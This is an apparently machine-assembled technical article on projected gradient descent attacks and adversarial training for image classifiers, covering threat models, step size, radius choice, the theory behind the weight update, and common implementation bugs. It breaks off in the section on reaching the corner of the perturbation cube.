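# PGD attacks with random starts in adversarial training: step size, number of steps, perturbation radius and failure modes

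## Adversarial examples, the allowed perturbation and the gradient-sign step

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, but after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, the network gives it a different label. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by generating such images throughout training and teaching the network to label them correctly. The usual method for generating them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point near the original image and repeatedly takes small steps in a direction that raises the network's error. Researchers often use PGD to test the trained network as well.

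Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, called these inputs adversarial examples and found them by optimisation. One of their datasets was MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of 784 pixels. For a small network on MNIST, a typical adversarial distortion of about 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times larger left it at 51%. The other dataset common in this literature is CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs.

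### The allowed perturbation

Any classifier fails if the attacker may replace the whole picture, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model that states exactly which changes are allowed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a set S of allowed perturbations, where a perturbation δ is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the input x. In the most common choice of S, the attacker may change every coordinate by at most ε. A coordinate is one colour value of one pixel, so a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The largest absolute entry of a vector is called its ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity"), so the allowed images form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. This ball is a cube, and at its corners every coordinate has changed by the full ε.

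The usual radius on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing these values by 255 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 8/255 equals eight of the original units. A red value of 120 may therefore become anything from 112 to 128, and every other value in the image may change by as much at the same time. A value of 250 may rise only to 255, because the result must be a valid image.

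Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified a small radius in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by arguing that a classifier should not react to differences too fine for the sensor or file format to record. By that standard the limit would be about 1/255. A radius of 8/255 rests on Mądry and colleagues' looser idea that S should capture which images look alike to a person, though it does so only roughly. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) note in *Lecture 11* that small rotations and shifts of the whole picture are natural changes too. These generally fall outside the ball, so robustness inside it does not guarantee robustness to them.

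The attacker in this setting also knows the network's weights (a "white-box" attack). Without them there would be no exact gradient to follow.

### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L(θ, x, y) small on average. The loss is a number that grows as the network puts less probability on the correct label y. Adversarial training replaces the loss at x with the worst loss anywhere in the allowed set:

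min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation, in brackets, holds the weights fixed and searches for the perturbation that increases the loss most, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that perturbation. The worst perturbation changes as the weights change, so the search has to start over on every batch of training images.

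Solving the inner problem exactly is infeasible for a network of realistic size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves all cases in reasonable time. Training therefore uses whatever perturbation an approximate attack finds. The loss there can't exceed the true maximum and may be far below it. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that adversarial training pushes down a lower bound on the worst-case loss. As a result, the loss can fall at the perturbations the attack finds but stay high elsewhere in the cube.

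### Why the step is a sign

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that coordinate increases. For a small perturbation the loss is approximately linear:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … (one term for each coordinate)

The attacker wants the sum of the terms gᵢδᵢ to be as large as possible while every δᵢ stays between −ε and ε. No coordinate's limit depends on any other, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = ε; if it is negative, the best choice is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the term contributes ε|gᵢ|. The whole solution is

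δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the linearised loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries (the ℓ1 norm of g). Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, reaches the same answer through Hölder's inequality, which also proves that nothing else in the cube does better.

The other common threat model limits the ℓ2 norm of δ, which is its Euclidean length. Under this limit, a larger change to one coordinate leaves less room for changes to the others. The best step is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which points along the gradient and has a gain of ε‖g‖₂. In the example below, the gradient is g = (6, −3, 2), whose ℓ2 norm is 7, and the perturbation is measured in pixel units of 1/255.

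| Limit on the perturbation | Best step | Rise in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate at most 8 | (8, −8, 8) | 8 × (6 + 3 + 2) = 88 |
| Euclidean length at most 8 | (6.9, −3.4, 2.3) | 8 × 7 = 56 |
| Euclidean length at most 13.9 | (11.9, −5.9, 4.0) | 13.9 × 7 ≈ 97 |

Under the coordinate limit, the third coordinate moves as far as the first even though the loss is only a third as sensitive to it, because moving one coordinate less does not allow another to move more. The last row gives the ℓ2 attacker a step with the same Euclidean length as the corner (8, −8, 8). That step raises the loss more, but it moves the first coordinate by 11.9, which is outside the cube. A radius therefore means little without knowing the norm. On CIFAR-10, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is about 1.74 from the original image in Euclidean distance, or about 55 times the radius.

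The formula may also explain why such small changes do harm. If the entries of the gradient have average magnitude m and there are n coordinates, the gain is ε·m·n, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this, arguing that neural networks behave linearly enough for the many small contributions to add up. For logistic regression, where the loss depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, the sign step is exactly the worst case. The error rate of their logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% at a radius of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. That radius is large by CIFAR-10 standards, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read the perturbed digits easily.

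Andriushchenko and Flammarion note that the sign step is sure to find the optimum if the gradient is constant throughout the ball. In a deep network, the gradient can change between the centre and the corner, so a step that uses only its value at the centre may produce a fairly harmless perturbation.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, takes a single sign step of size ε from the clean image. They also trained networks with a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and FGSM images, recomputing the FGSM images against the network's current parameters. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.25, this training reduced one type of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. With training on random noise of the same size, the error stayed between 86% and 91%. The FGSM result was encouraging, but it was measured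 with the same attack used in training.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, split the single jump into small ones. Their basic iterative method starts at the clean image and repeats one update:

x ← Clip( x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at the current x) )

Here α is the step size, and Clip moves any coordinate that is more than ε from the original, or outside the valid pixel range, to the nearest allowed value. Each step uses a fresh gradient, so the search can change direction when the loss curves. They set α to one pixel unit and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps. At a radius of 8 that is ten steps, two more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the ball. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, this method fooled a standard network more often than FGSM did at radii below 48 pixel units.

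Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) recount in *Fast is better than free* that iterative attacks defeated networks trained on single-step FGSM examples, and that the lasting response came from Mądry and colleagues, who started the iteration at a random point in the ball and trained on the result. This attack is PGD with a random start, though some authors also use "PGD" for the version that starts at the clean image. The attack increases the loss, but it is called "descent" by a convention from optimisation, since ascending the loss is the same as descending its negative.

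All of these methods cost the same per step. A forward pass runs the input through the network to get the loss, and a backward pass carries the derivatives back, either to the input or to the weights. One forward-backward pass gives one gradient, so FGSM takes one pass per image and a k-step attack takes k. Training needs one more to update the weights. Seven-step PGD training thus makes eight passes over a batch where ordinary training makes one, and FGSM training makes two. (Wong and colleagues round the slowdown for k steps to a factor of k.)

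Testing can take more computation than training. A 50-step attack with ten restarts (runs from different random points) takes up to 500 passes per image. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) calculate that one 1,000-step run over the ImageNet test set uses as many passes as 100 epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one trip through the training data.

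### Ceilings from attacks, floors from certificates

Ideally, papers would report worst-case accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly both without perturbation and under every perturbation in S. Computing it means solving the same NP-hard problem as before, so papers instead report robust accuracy under a named attack, the share of images that the network still labels correctly after that attack.

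An attack that changes a network's label for an image proves that the network is not robust on that image, because the harmful perturbation can be inspected, but a failed attack does not prove robustness, since a better one might have succeeded. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a paper on combining verification methods, notes that if an attack breaks a fraction E of the inputs, at most 1 − E can be robust. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a stronger attack lowers the bound. With the same weights, one CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Its worst-case accuracy is at most 45.8% and could be much lower.

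A certificate is a proof that no perturbation of a given size changes the label of a given image. The simplest method that Melis and colleagues describe is interval bound propagation. It starts from the full range of each input coordinate, x − ε to x + ε, and computes lower and upper bounds on the outputs of each layer. The last layer's bounds give a range for each class's score. If the correct class must score at least 2.1 and no other class can exceed 1.9, no allowed perturbation can change the label, including those that no attack has tried. If the upper bound for another class is 2.3, the method can't settle whether the label could change, because the ranges are wider than what the network can produce. More exact methods exist, but their running time can grow exponentially.

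Certified accuracy counts the images that are both correctly labelled and certified. Both conditions matter, since a certificate at a misclassified image guarantees only that the network stays wrong nearby, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, points out. For any one network, test set and threat model, the quantities line up like this:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under any attack

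This ordering also helps catch software errors, because an accuracy under attack below the certified accuracy would mean a bug in the proof or the code. "Empirical robust accuracy" usually means accuracy under attack, but *Cascading Robustness Verification* uses it for the share of inputs that a verifier has proved robust.

Certificates have not replaced attacks, mostly because adversarially trained networks are hard to certify and training for certification lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified-training methods, reports 34.9% certified accuracy for a method called TAPS, with only 49.8% of unperturbed images classified correctly. The network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of unperturbed images correctly. Either network could have the higher worst-case accuracy, because the 45.8% that the Mądry network scores under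 attack is an upper bound and the 34.9% for TAPS is a lower bound.

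## How PGD generates training examples

One iteration of adversarial training attacks a batch of images and then updates the weights. For pixel values between 0 and 1, k attack steps and a learning rate η (which sets the size of the weight update), it looks like this:

```
given a batch of images x with labels y, and the current weights θ

δ ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x            keep pixel values valid

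repeat k times:
    g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
    δ ← δ + α · sign(g)              sign step
    δ ← clip(δ, −ε, ε)               back inside the radius
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x        back inside the pixel range

θ ← θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

The first line of the attack draws a random offset for each coordinate separately, and the second trims any draw that would make a pixel value invalid. For example, in units of 1/255, a draw of +7 on a colour value of 250 shrinks to +5. Later steps can also produce invalid values, so *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of the paths that PGD follows, clips to both the perturbation radius and the valid pixel range after every update. The order of the two clips does not matter, because each can only move a coordinate towards its clean value. Together they form the "projection" in the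 method's name, which returns the nearest allowed image.

The PGD loop can be followed by hand with two coordinates. In this example, the radius is 8 and the step size is 2, both in pixel units, and the random start is at (5, −7). The example assumes that the loss always rises with both coordinates, so both gradient signs stay positive, and that neither pixel is near the end of its range.

| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
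|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | −7 |
| 1 | 7 | −5 |
| 2 | 8 (clipped from 9) | −3 |
| 3 | 8 | −1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |

The loss is highest at the corner (8, 8), but the attack stops one unit short of it because seven steps of 2 cover 14 units and the cube is 16 wide. Without the projection, the first coordinate would have ended at 19. In a real network, the signs of the gradient can change between steps. If increasing the first coordinate began to lower the loss after step 4, step 5 would move that coordinate from 8 back to 6.

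Some implementations draw the start differently. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises disagreement between the network's predictions on the clean and the perturbed image. *Torchattacks* (Kim, 2020), a report on a software library of attacks, describes a TRADES attack that starts from the clean image plus Gaussian noise scaled by 0.001. Without noise, the attack would never move, because the two predictions are identical at the clean image, so the penalty is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero.

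After the last step, the code treats δ as a constant and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. It uses the final point even if the loss was higher at an earlier one. Mądry and colleagues trained only on the perturbed images. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which brought adversarial training to ImageNet, mixed clean and perturbed images in each batch and used a parameter to set their relative weight in the loss.

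### Many maxima with similar losses

A deep network's loss can have many local maxima inside the cube, points from which every small move lowers the loss. Gradient steps may end at any of them, so the inner search can miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues examined how much this matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for networks with and without adversarial training.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" first ran PGD 20 times on the same image, each time from a new random point. The loss rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a small number of steps, and the runs ended at similar values, especially on CIFAR-10. The paper then ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five examples from the MNIST and CIFAR-10 evaluation sets, continuing until the loss stopped rising. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, and they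 were much lower for the adversarially trained networks than for the normally trained ones.

The end points were far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the ball. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, that distance is roughly 1.4, or about four fifths of the distance from the clean image to a corner of the ball. The perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the clean image, a direction in which the linear approximation behind FGSM would predict a lower loss.

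Cevher's seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show the same pattern. Perturbations from different starts stay apart, while their losses cluster around a value much larger than the clean loss. In a recent study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss also levelled off before the twentieth step at both radii.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these observations that PGD is a "universal" adversary among first-order attacks, meaning attacks that use only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They granted that better maxima may exist, but they found none in 100,000 restarts, so they expected other gradient methods to have trouble finding them too. They compared this with cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computation can break it. Because machine learning relies almost entirely on first-order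 methods, they thought a network that withstands PGD should withstand every attack then in use. Stronger gradient-based attacks have since weakened that claim.

The study was also narrow evidence for such a broad conjecture. It covered a handful of images, and 100,000 points are very few in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. All the runs used the same method on the same loss, so they could all have missed the same better maxima. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) gives limited theoretical support by proving that projected gradient ascent finds a local maximum for a two-layer network with a quadratic loss. The result concerns a much simpler network, and a local maximum may still be far below the global one.

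### Danskin's theorem and the weight update

Even if the search finds the worst perturbation δ, the weight update in the last line of the loop is not obviously correct. The update should reduce the worst-case loss φ(θ), which is the inner maximum of the min-max problem. The δ that attains this maximum depends on the weights θ, but the loop holds δ fixed when it differentiates the loss with respect to θ.

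Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this is correct. The set S must be closed and bounded, and the loss must be differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

gradient of φ(θ) = gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

An ordinary backward pass on the perturbed image therefore gives the exact gradient of the worst-case loss, so there is no need to differentiate through the attack steps. For example, let the loss be θδ, with a single weight θ and δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 3, the maximiser is δ = 1. Holding δ fixed at 1 makes the loss θ, which has slope 1, the same as the slope of |θ| at θ = 3.

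When there are several maximisers, by the theorem, the rate at which φ changes as the weights move in a direction h is the largest value of h · (gradient of L with respect to θ) over all of them. A direction with a negative rate therefore lowers the loss at every maximiser.

Mądry and colleagues derived a stronger corollary, that the negative gradient at any one maximiser, if it is not zero, is a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) disproved this with a counterexample. In Cevher's slides the counterexample is the loss θδ at θ = 0, where every δ gives a loss of zero and is therefore a maximiser. At δ = 1 the gradient is 1, so the update moves θ below zero and increases the worst-case loss, |θ|, however small the learning rate.

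The original proof correctly shows that φ rises along the positive gradient, but its last step is wrong because it does not follow that φ falls in the opposite direction. This would follow if φ were smooth, but φ is a maximum, which can have a kink. For example, |θ| rises as θ moves away from zero in either direction.

No update could have helped at θ = 0, which is already the minimum of |θ|, but the failure can also occur where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie for the maximum, and the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 2) and (1, −1). An update against the first gradient changes the weights by (−η, −2η). To first order, the loss at the first perturbation falls by 5η, but the loss at the second rises by η, so the worst-case loss rises by η. Reducing only the first weight by η would have lowered both losses by η.

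Exact ties are probably rare in a trained network, but near-ties may not be, because PGD finds many maxima with similar losses. A weight update of ordinary size could therefore lower one maximum and leave another as the new, higher worst case. Latorre and colleagues propose computing the update from several perturbations to approximate the direction that lowers φ fastest.

Many real networks also violate the theorem's assumptions because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, or max-pooling layers. Both make the gradient jump at certain points. Mądry and colleagues reply that these points form a set of measure zero, so training should never land exactly on one.

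The other violation is that PGD returns only an approximate maximiser. They respond by applying the theorem to a smaller set of perturbations in which the local maximum is the global one. This justifies an update against an attacker confined to that smaller set, which is a weaker goal than the original. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the inner solution is far from optimal, the gradient can mislead the weight update, and notes that in practice people stop the attack early.

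Some later theory allows for approximate solutions. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training converges, under its own assumptions, if each perturbation meets a criterion for being close enough to a maximiser. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) proves a version of Danskin's theorem for approximate optimisers, but it still requires a continuously differentiable function, so it does not cover ReLU units.

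The better reason to trust the update is that it works in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily during training, although they measured that loss with PGD itself. Early in training, Latorre and colleagues' corrected method gained robustness faster than PGD training in networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales the network's internal values). With ReLU units and batch normalisation, ordinary PGD training still did better, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory can't explain why.

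### Settings and results from 2017

Mądry and colleagues ran one attack per image in each batch, with no restarts. They argue that training passes over the data many times, so each image gets a new random start in every epoch. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports training on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, which gives each image about 200 starts, though each is against different weights. Ten restarts per batch would make the attack take ten times as much computation. During testing, the weights are fixed and there are no later epochs, so any additional starts must come from restarts. Pang and colleagues likewise use no restarts in training and five in evaluation.

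The settings and main results follow. The radius and step size are in units of 1/255 for CIFAR-10 and on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST.

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 8 | 0.3 |
| Attack in training | 7 steps of 2 | 40 steps of 0.01 |
| Clean accuracy | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| Robust accuracy, same number of steps | 50.0% | 93.2% |
| Robust accuracy, strongest PGD test | 45.8% (20 steps) | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) |

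Without adversarial training, the same CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 95.2% of clean images and 3.5% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised robust accuracy by 42 points.

On MNIST, going from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while using 20 starts of 40 steps each lowered it to 90.4%. So restarts can matter in a test even where the final losses cluster tightly, presumably because a small difference in loss can decide whether the label changes. An attack with a different loss function, based on the gap between class scores, was slightly weaker than PGD on both datasets, leaving accuracy at 46.8% on CIFAR-10 after 30 steps and 94.0% on MNIST after 40. Mądry and colleagues took such results as support for their conjecture.

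Network size also mattered. The CIFAR-10 figures come from a network with layers ten times wider than those of the standard version. The standard version reached 79.4% accuracy on clean images and 43.7% against 20-step PGD. PGD training could make very small networks predict the same class for every image, although ordinary training gave them useful accuracy.

These numbers are now out of date. Pang and colleagues used better-tuned settings to train a wide network against PGD. It reached 86.1% clean accuracy, 56.6% under ten-step PGD with five restarts, and 52.2% under AutoAttack, a standard test made up of a fixed set of four attacks. They found that robust accuracy was surprisingly sensitive to ordinary training settings. A slight change in weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, could lower it by more than seven percentage points. *Solving adversarial examples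 requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that adversarial training is still the dominant defence, and that the leading methods add synthetic training images or extra terms in the loss.

### Errors that weaken the attack

Bugs that weaken the training attack are easy to miss because they make the metrics look better. Weaker perturbations are easier to classify, so the training loss falls faster and clean accuracy stays higher. If the test uses the same faulty code, measured robust accuracy also goes up.

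Mismatched units are a common source of error. Mądry and colleagues state the CIFAR-10 radius on the 0-to-255 scale and the MNIST radius on the 0-to-1 scale. A radius of 8 applied to images between 0 and 1 lets the attack replace the whole image, and the collapse in accuracy makes the mistake obvious. The reverse mistake, a radius of 8/255 on images between 0 and 255, lets each pixel value change by only about 0.03, so training runs smoothly with practically no attack.

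Input normalisation causes a subtler version of the same error. Many data pipelines subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 on the 0-to-1 scale. If the attack then applies a radius of 8/255 to the normalised values, the pixels change by at most a quarter of that, about 2/255. Clipping the normalised values to the range 0 to 1 also corrupts the image, because every value darker than average is negative and gets set to zero. Kim tells users to pass images scaled between 0 and 1 and to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the radius and the clips apply to the original pixel scale. Settings copied from examples also need checking. The PGD call printed in Kim's report, for instance, takes two steps and switches the random start off.

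Without the clip to the radius, a coordinate can drift as far as 22 units in seven steps of 2, so training becomes harder than intended. Without the clip to the pixel range, the search includes impossible images, and the attack becomes weaker if the code clips to that range only at the end. For example, if the attack pushes a black MNIST pixel from 0 to −0.3, the late clip returns it to 0 and removes that part of the perturbation. The pseudocode of Wong and colleagues shows only the clip to the radius, so anyone implementing it has to add the clip to the pixel range.

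A gradient is stale if it was computed at an earlier point or with earlier weights. The update formula printed by Mądry and colleagues can lead to this mistake because it evaluates the gradient at the clean image x, while the method needs it at the current point. Code that followed the formula exactly would add the same signs at every step and move toward the FGSM corner, using several times as much compute as FGSM. Kim's version correctly evaluates the gradient at the current point.

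In PyTorch, a neural network library, a backward pass by default adds its result to any gradient already in memory. If the code does not clear the perturbation's gradient between steps, each step follows the sign of a running sum and responds late when the gradient changes direction. This does not always hurt, and some attacks accumulate gradients deliberately as momentum, but the result is no longer plain PGD. Gradients for the weights can accumulate in the same way, so that the weight update combines the gradient at the final point with those from all the intermediate points. Perturbations stored from an earlier epoch are also out of date, because they were computed for weights the network no longer has.

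The attack can run with batch normalisation in either training mode or evaluation mode. The layer rescales each channel of the network's internal values by a mean and a variance, which it computes from the current batch in training mode and takes from running averages of earlier training batches in evaluation mode. The batch and running statistics usually converge in ordinary training, but *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) found that under adversarial training the batch variance still differed from the running variance on certain channels. The network therefore computes a slightly different function in each mode, and the attack follows the gradients of the mode it runs in. In training mode, each forward pass of the attack also updates the running averages, so unfinished perturbations influence the statistics that the network later uses at test time.

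During adversarial training, whether the attack runs with the network in training or evaluation mode seems to matter little for robustness. When Pang and colleagues switched the attack from training to evaluation mode on six architectures, clean accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.9 points, while accuracy under ten-step PGD changed by less than 0.6 points in either direction. Leaving the network in training mode during a test is an error, because its prediction for an image then depends on the other images in the batch, and the measured accuracy is not that of the network as it would be used.

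## Choosing the radius, the number of steps and the step size

In PGD training, the radius determines which perturbations the network has to withstand. The number of steps and the step size control how well the attack searches inside that radius and how much compute it uses.

### The radius

Researchers use a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 mainly because Mądry and colleagues did, who stated the value without deriving it. Its main advantage now is that it makes results comparable, since accuracies at 8/255 and 6/255 measure robustness to perturbations of different sizes. Other datasets have their own conventions, such as 0.3 on MNIST and 2/255 or 4/255 on ImageNet. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius.

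MNIST allows such a large radius because its digits are nearly black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter rescales the image and sets everything below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.4, an attacker with a radius of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, and the filter still outputs zero. Thresholding would damage a photograph, which carries much of its information in the intermediate values.

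The radius has a hard upper limit of 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than that can turn any image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues make this point about an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which was tested only with FGSM. The sensible limit for photographs is much lower. *ZeroGrad* (2021), a paper on single-step training that includes results at 16/255, objects to comparisons at large radii because the attack can change the real class of some images. If a perturbed image of a cat really looks like a dog, training on it with the label "cat" teaches the network the wrong class.

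The radius is also a poor measure of how visible a perturbation is. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, tested the robust MNIST network with an attack that limits the total change across the image but lets single pixels change by any amount. At one setting, the largest pixel change in the attack's successful examples averaged 0.8, and the absolute changes summed to about 19. In PGD examples with the same largest change, the sum was about 271 and the images looked much noisier, although they fooled the network 99.9% of the time, against 40% for the other attack. Even at a radius of 0.3, where PGD did poorly in this test, its noise was easy to see. A network trained at 0.3 can therefore fail on changes that look smaller than the ones it resists.

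### When training collapses

Sharma and Chen also retrained the MNIST network at ten radii from 0.1 to 1.0 and tested it each time with the same kind of PGD attack they had used in training.

| Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 95.5% |
| 0.2 | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.4 | 11.35% | 11.35% |

The two accuracies were also equal at every larger radius, both 11.35% except in one case, where both were 10.28%. Of the 10,000 digits in the MNIST test set, 1,135 are ones and 1,028 are sevens, so each of these networks almost certainly gave every image the same label.

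Sharma and Chen consider the failure understandable because perturbations of this size are plainly visible. That may explain the results above 0.5, but not the one at 0.4. At that radius, black pixels can rise only to 0.4 and white ones can fall only to 0.6, so a threshold at 0.5 would still recover the strokes of most digits. The sudden fall from 91% to a constant answer looks more like an optimisation failure.

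An attack cannot raise the loss of a network that gives the same output for every image. With ten equally common classes, a network that always gives each class a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Early in training, the loss on perturbed images can easily exceed this, so the quickest way to reduce it may be to learn a constant output.

Networks without enough capacity may never get past this point, as happened to the very small networks of Mądry and colleagues. Their capacity experiments on MNIST began with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and kept doubling the network's size. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, who studied how adversarial training changes the loss landscape, found that training at a large radius also made it harder for the optimiser to escape from a poor random initialisation, which could stop even a network with enough capacity.

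The usual remedy for a bad start to training is to increase the radius gradually. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, to prevent convergence to a constant classifier. They raised the radius linearly from zero to its full value over the first five of 15 epochs. For a final radius of 8/255, the radius after the first epoch is 1.6/255. The step size should grow with the radius, because a fixed step of 2/255 would move a coordinate more than halfway across a cube only 3.2/255 wide.

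Warm-up does not always work. In the same experiments, free adversarial training, which uses less compute and updates the weights after every attack step, collapsed at 12/255 even with warm-up. All five runs ended with a constant classifier that was right 18.5% of the time. Ten-step PGD training with the same warm-up and radius reached 38.3% robust accuracy. If neither a warm-up nor a larger network helps, the radius is probably too large for the task.

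### What a larger radius costs

A larger radius lowers clean accuracy long before training collapses. The results below come from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who tested each network at its training radius using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks were trained with ten-step PGD, and the ImageNet networks with FGSM, which worked at these radii.

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at that radius |
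|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 81.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 60.3% | 33.2% |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 91.9% | 52.1% |
| SVHN | 12/255 | 84.5% | 38.3% |
| ImageNet | 2/255 | 61.7% | 42.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 56.9% | 30.6% |
| ImageNet | 6/255 | 51.5% | 20.6% |

Doubling the radius on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy by almost 22 points. PGD may also overestimate robust accuracy more at large radii. For networks that the same authors trained with a single step and an extra loss term, robust accuracy was 3 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD at 8/255 (44.5% against 47.6%) and 8 points lower at 16/255 (20.6% against 28.9%).

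Most experiments train and test at the same radius, but the two can differ. A network is at least as accurate at a smaller test radius, provided the attack is equally good, because the smaller cube lies inside the larger one. Mądry and colleagues confirmed this on both datasets. Above the training radius there is no such guarantee, and their MNIST network lost accuracy sharply at radii slightly above 0.3. A thresholding filter would fail in the same way, since it blocks a change to a black pixel completely until the change crosses the threshold.

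Training below the test radius leaves the outer part of the test cube unexplored. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that single-step training at a reduced radius gave some robustness well beyond that radius, but less than PGD training at the full radius. Training above the test radius gives the network a margin but lowers its clean accuracy, and the margin may not be worth the lost accuracy. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network trained at 16/255 would probably score between 33%, its accuracy at 16/255, and 60%, its accuracy on clean images. The network trained at 8/255 scored 50%, which is inside that range, so these figures don't show which network is more robust at 8/255.

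### A different radius for each image

A single radius treats all images alike, although some are much easier to confuse with another class. Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training instead sets a radius for each correctly classified image. It searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's prediction, then trains the network on the perturbed image, with the perturbation capped at a maximum size. More ambiguous images therefore get a smaller radius.

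Instance-adaptive adversarial training instead stores a radius for each training image. It raises the radius if the network withstands a slightly larger attack on that image and lowers it if an attack at the current radius succeeds. Both methods should reduce clean accuracy less than a uniform radius does, because they use smaller radii where the network can't yet resist larger ones.

Standard tests use one radius for every image, so a network that saw many of its training images at 3/255 will probably do worse in a test at 8/255 than one that saw them all at 8/255. The adjustment can also reinforce itself, since the images on which the network is weakest get the weakest attacks. Per-image radii make most sense when clean accuracy matters a lot, or when the dataset contains many images that a full-radius perturbation could turn into a different class.

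### Can the attack reach the corner?

Once the radius is fixed, the steps have to be long enough to use it. A random start can put a coordinate anywhere between −ε and ε, and the best value may be at the opposite end. To cross the whole cube in k steps of size α, a coordinate needs

kα ≥ 2ε

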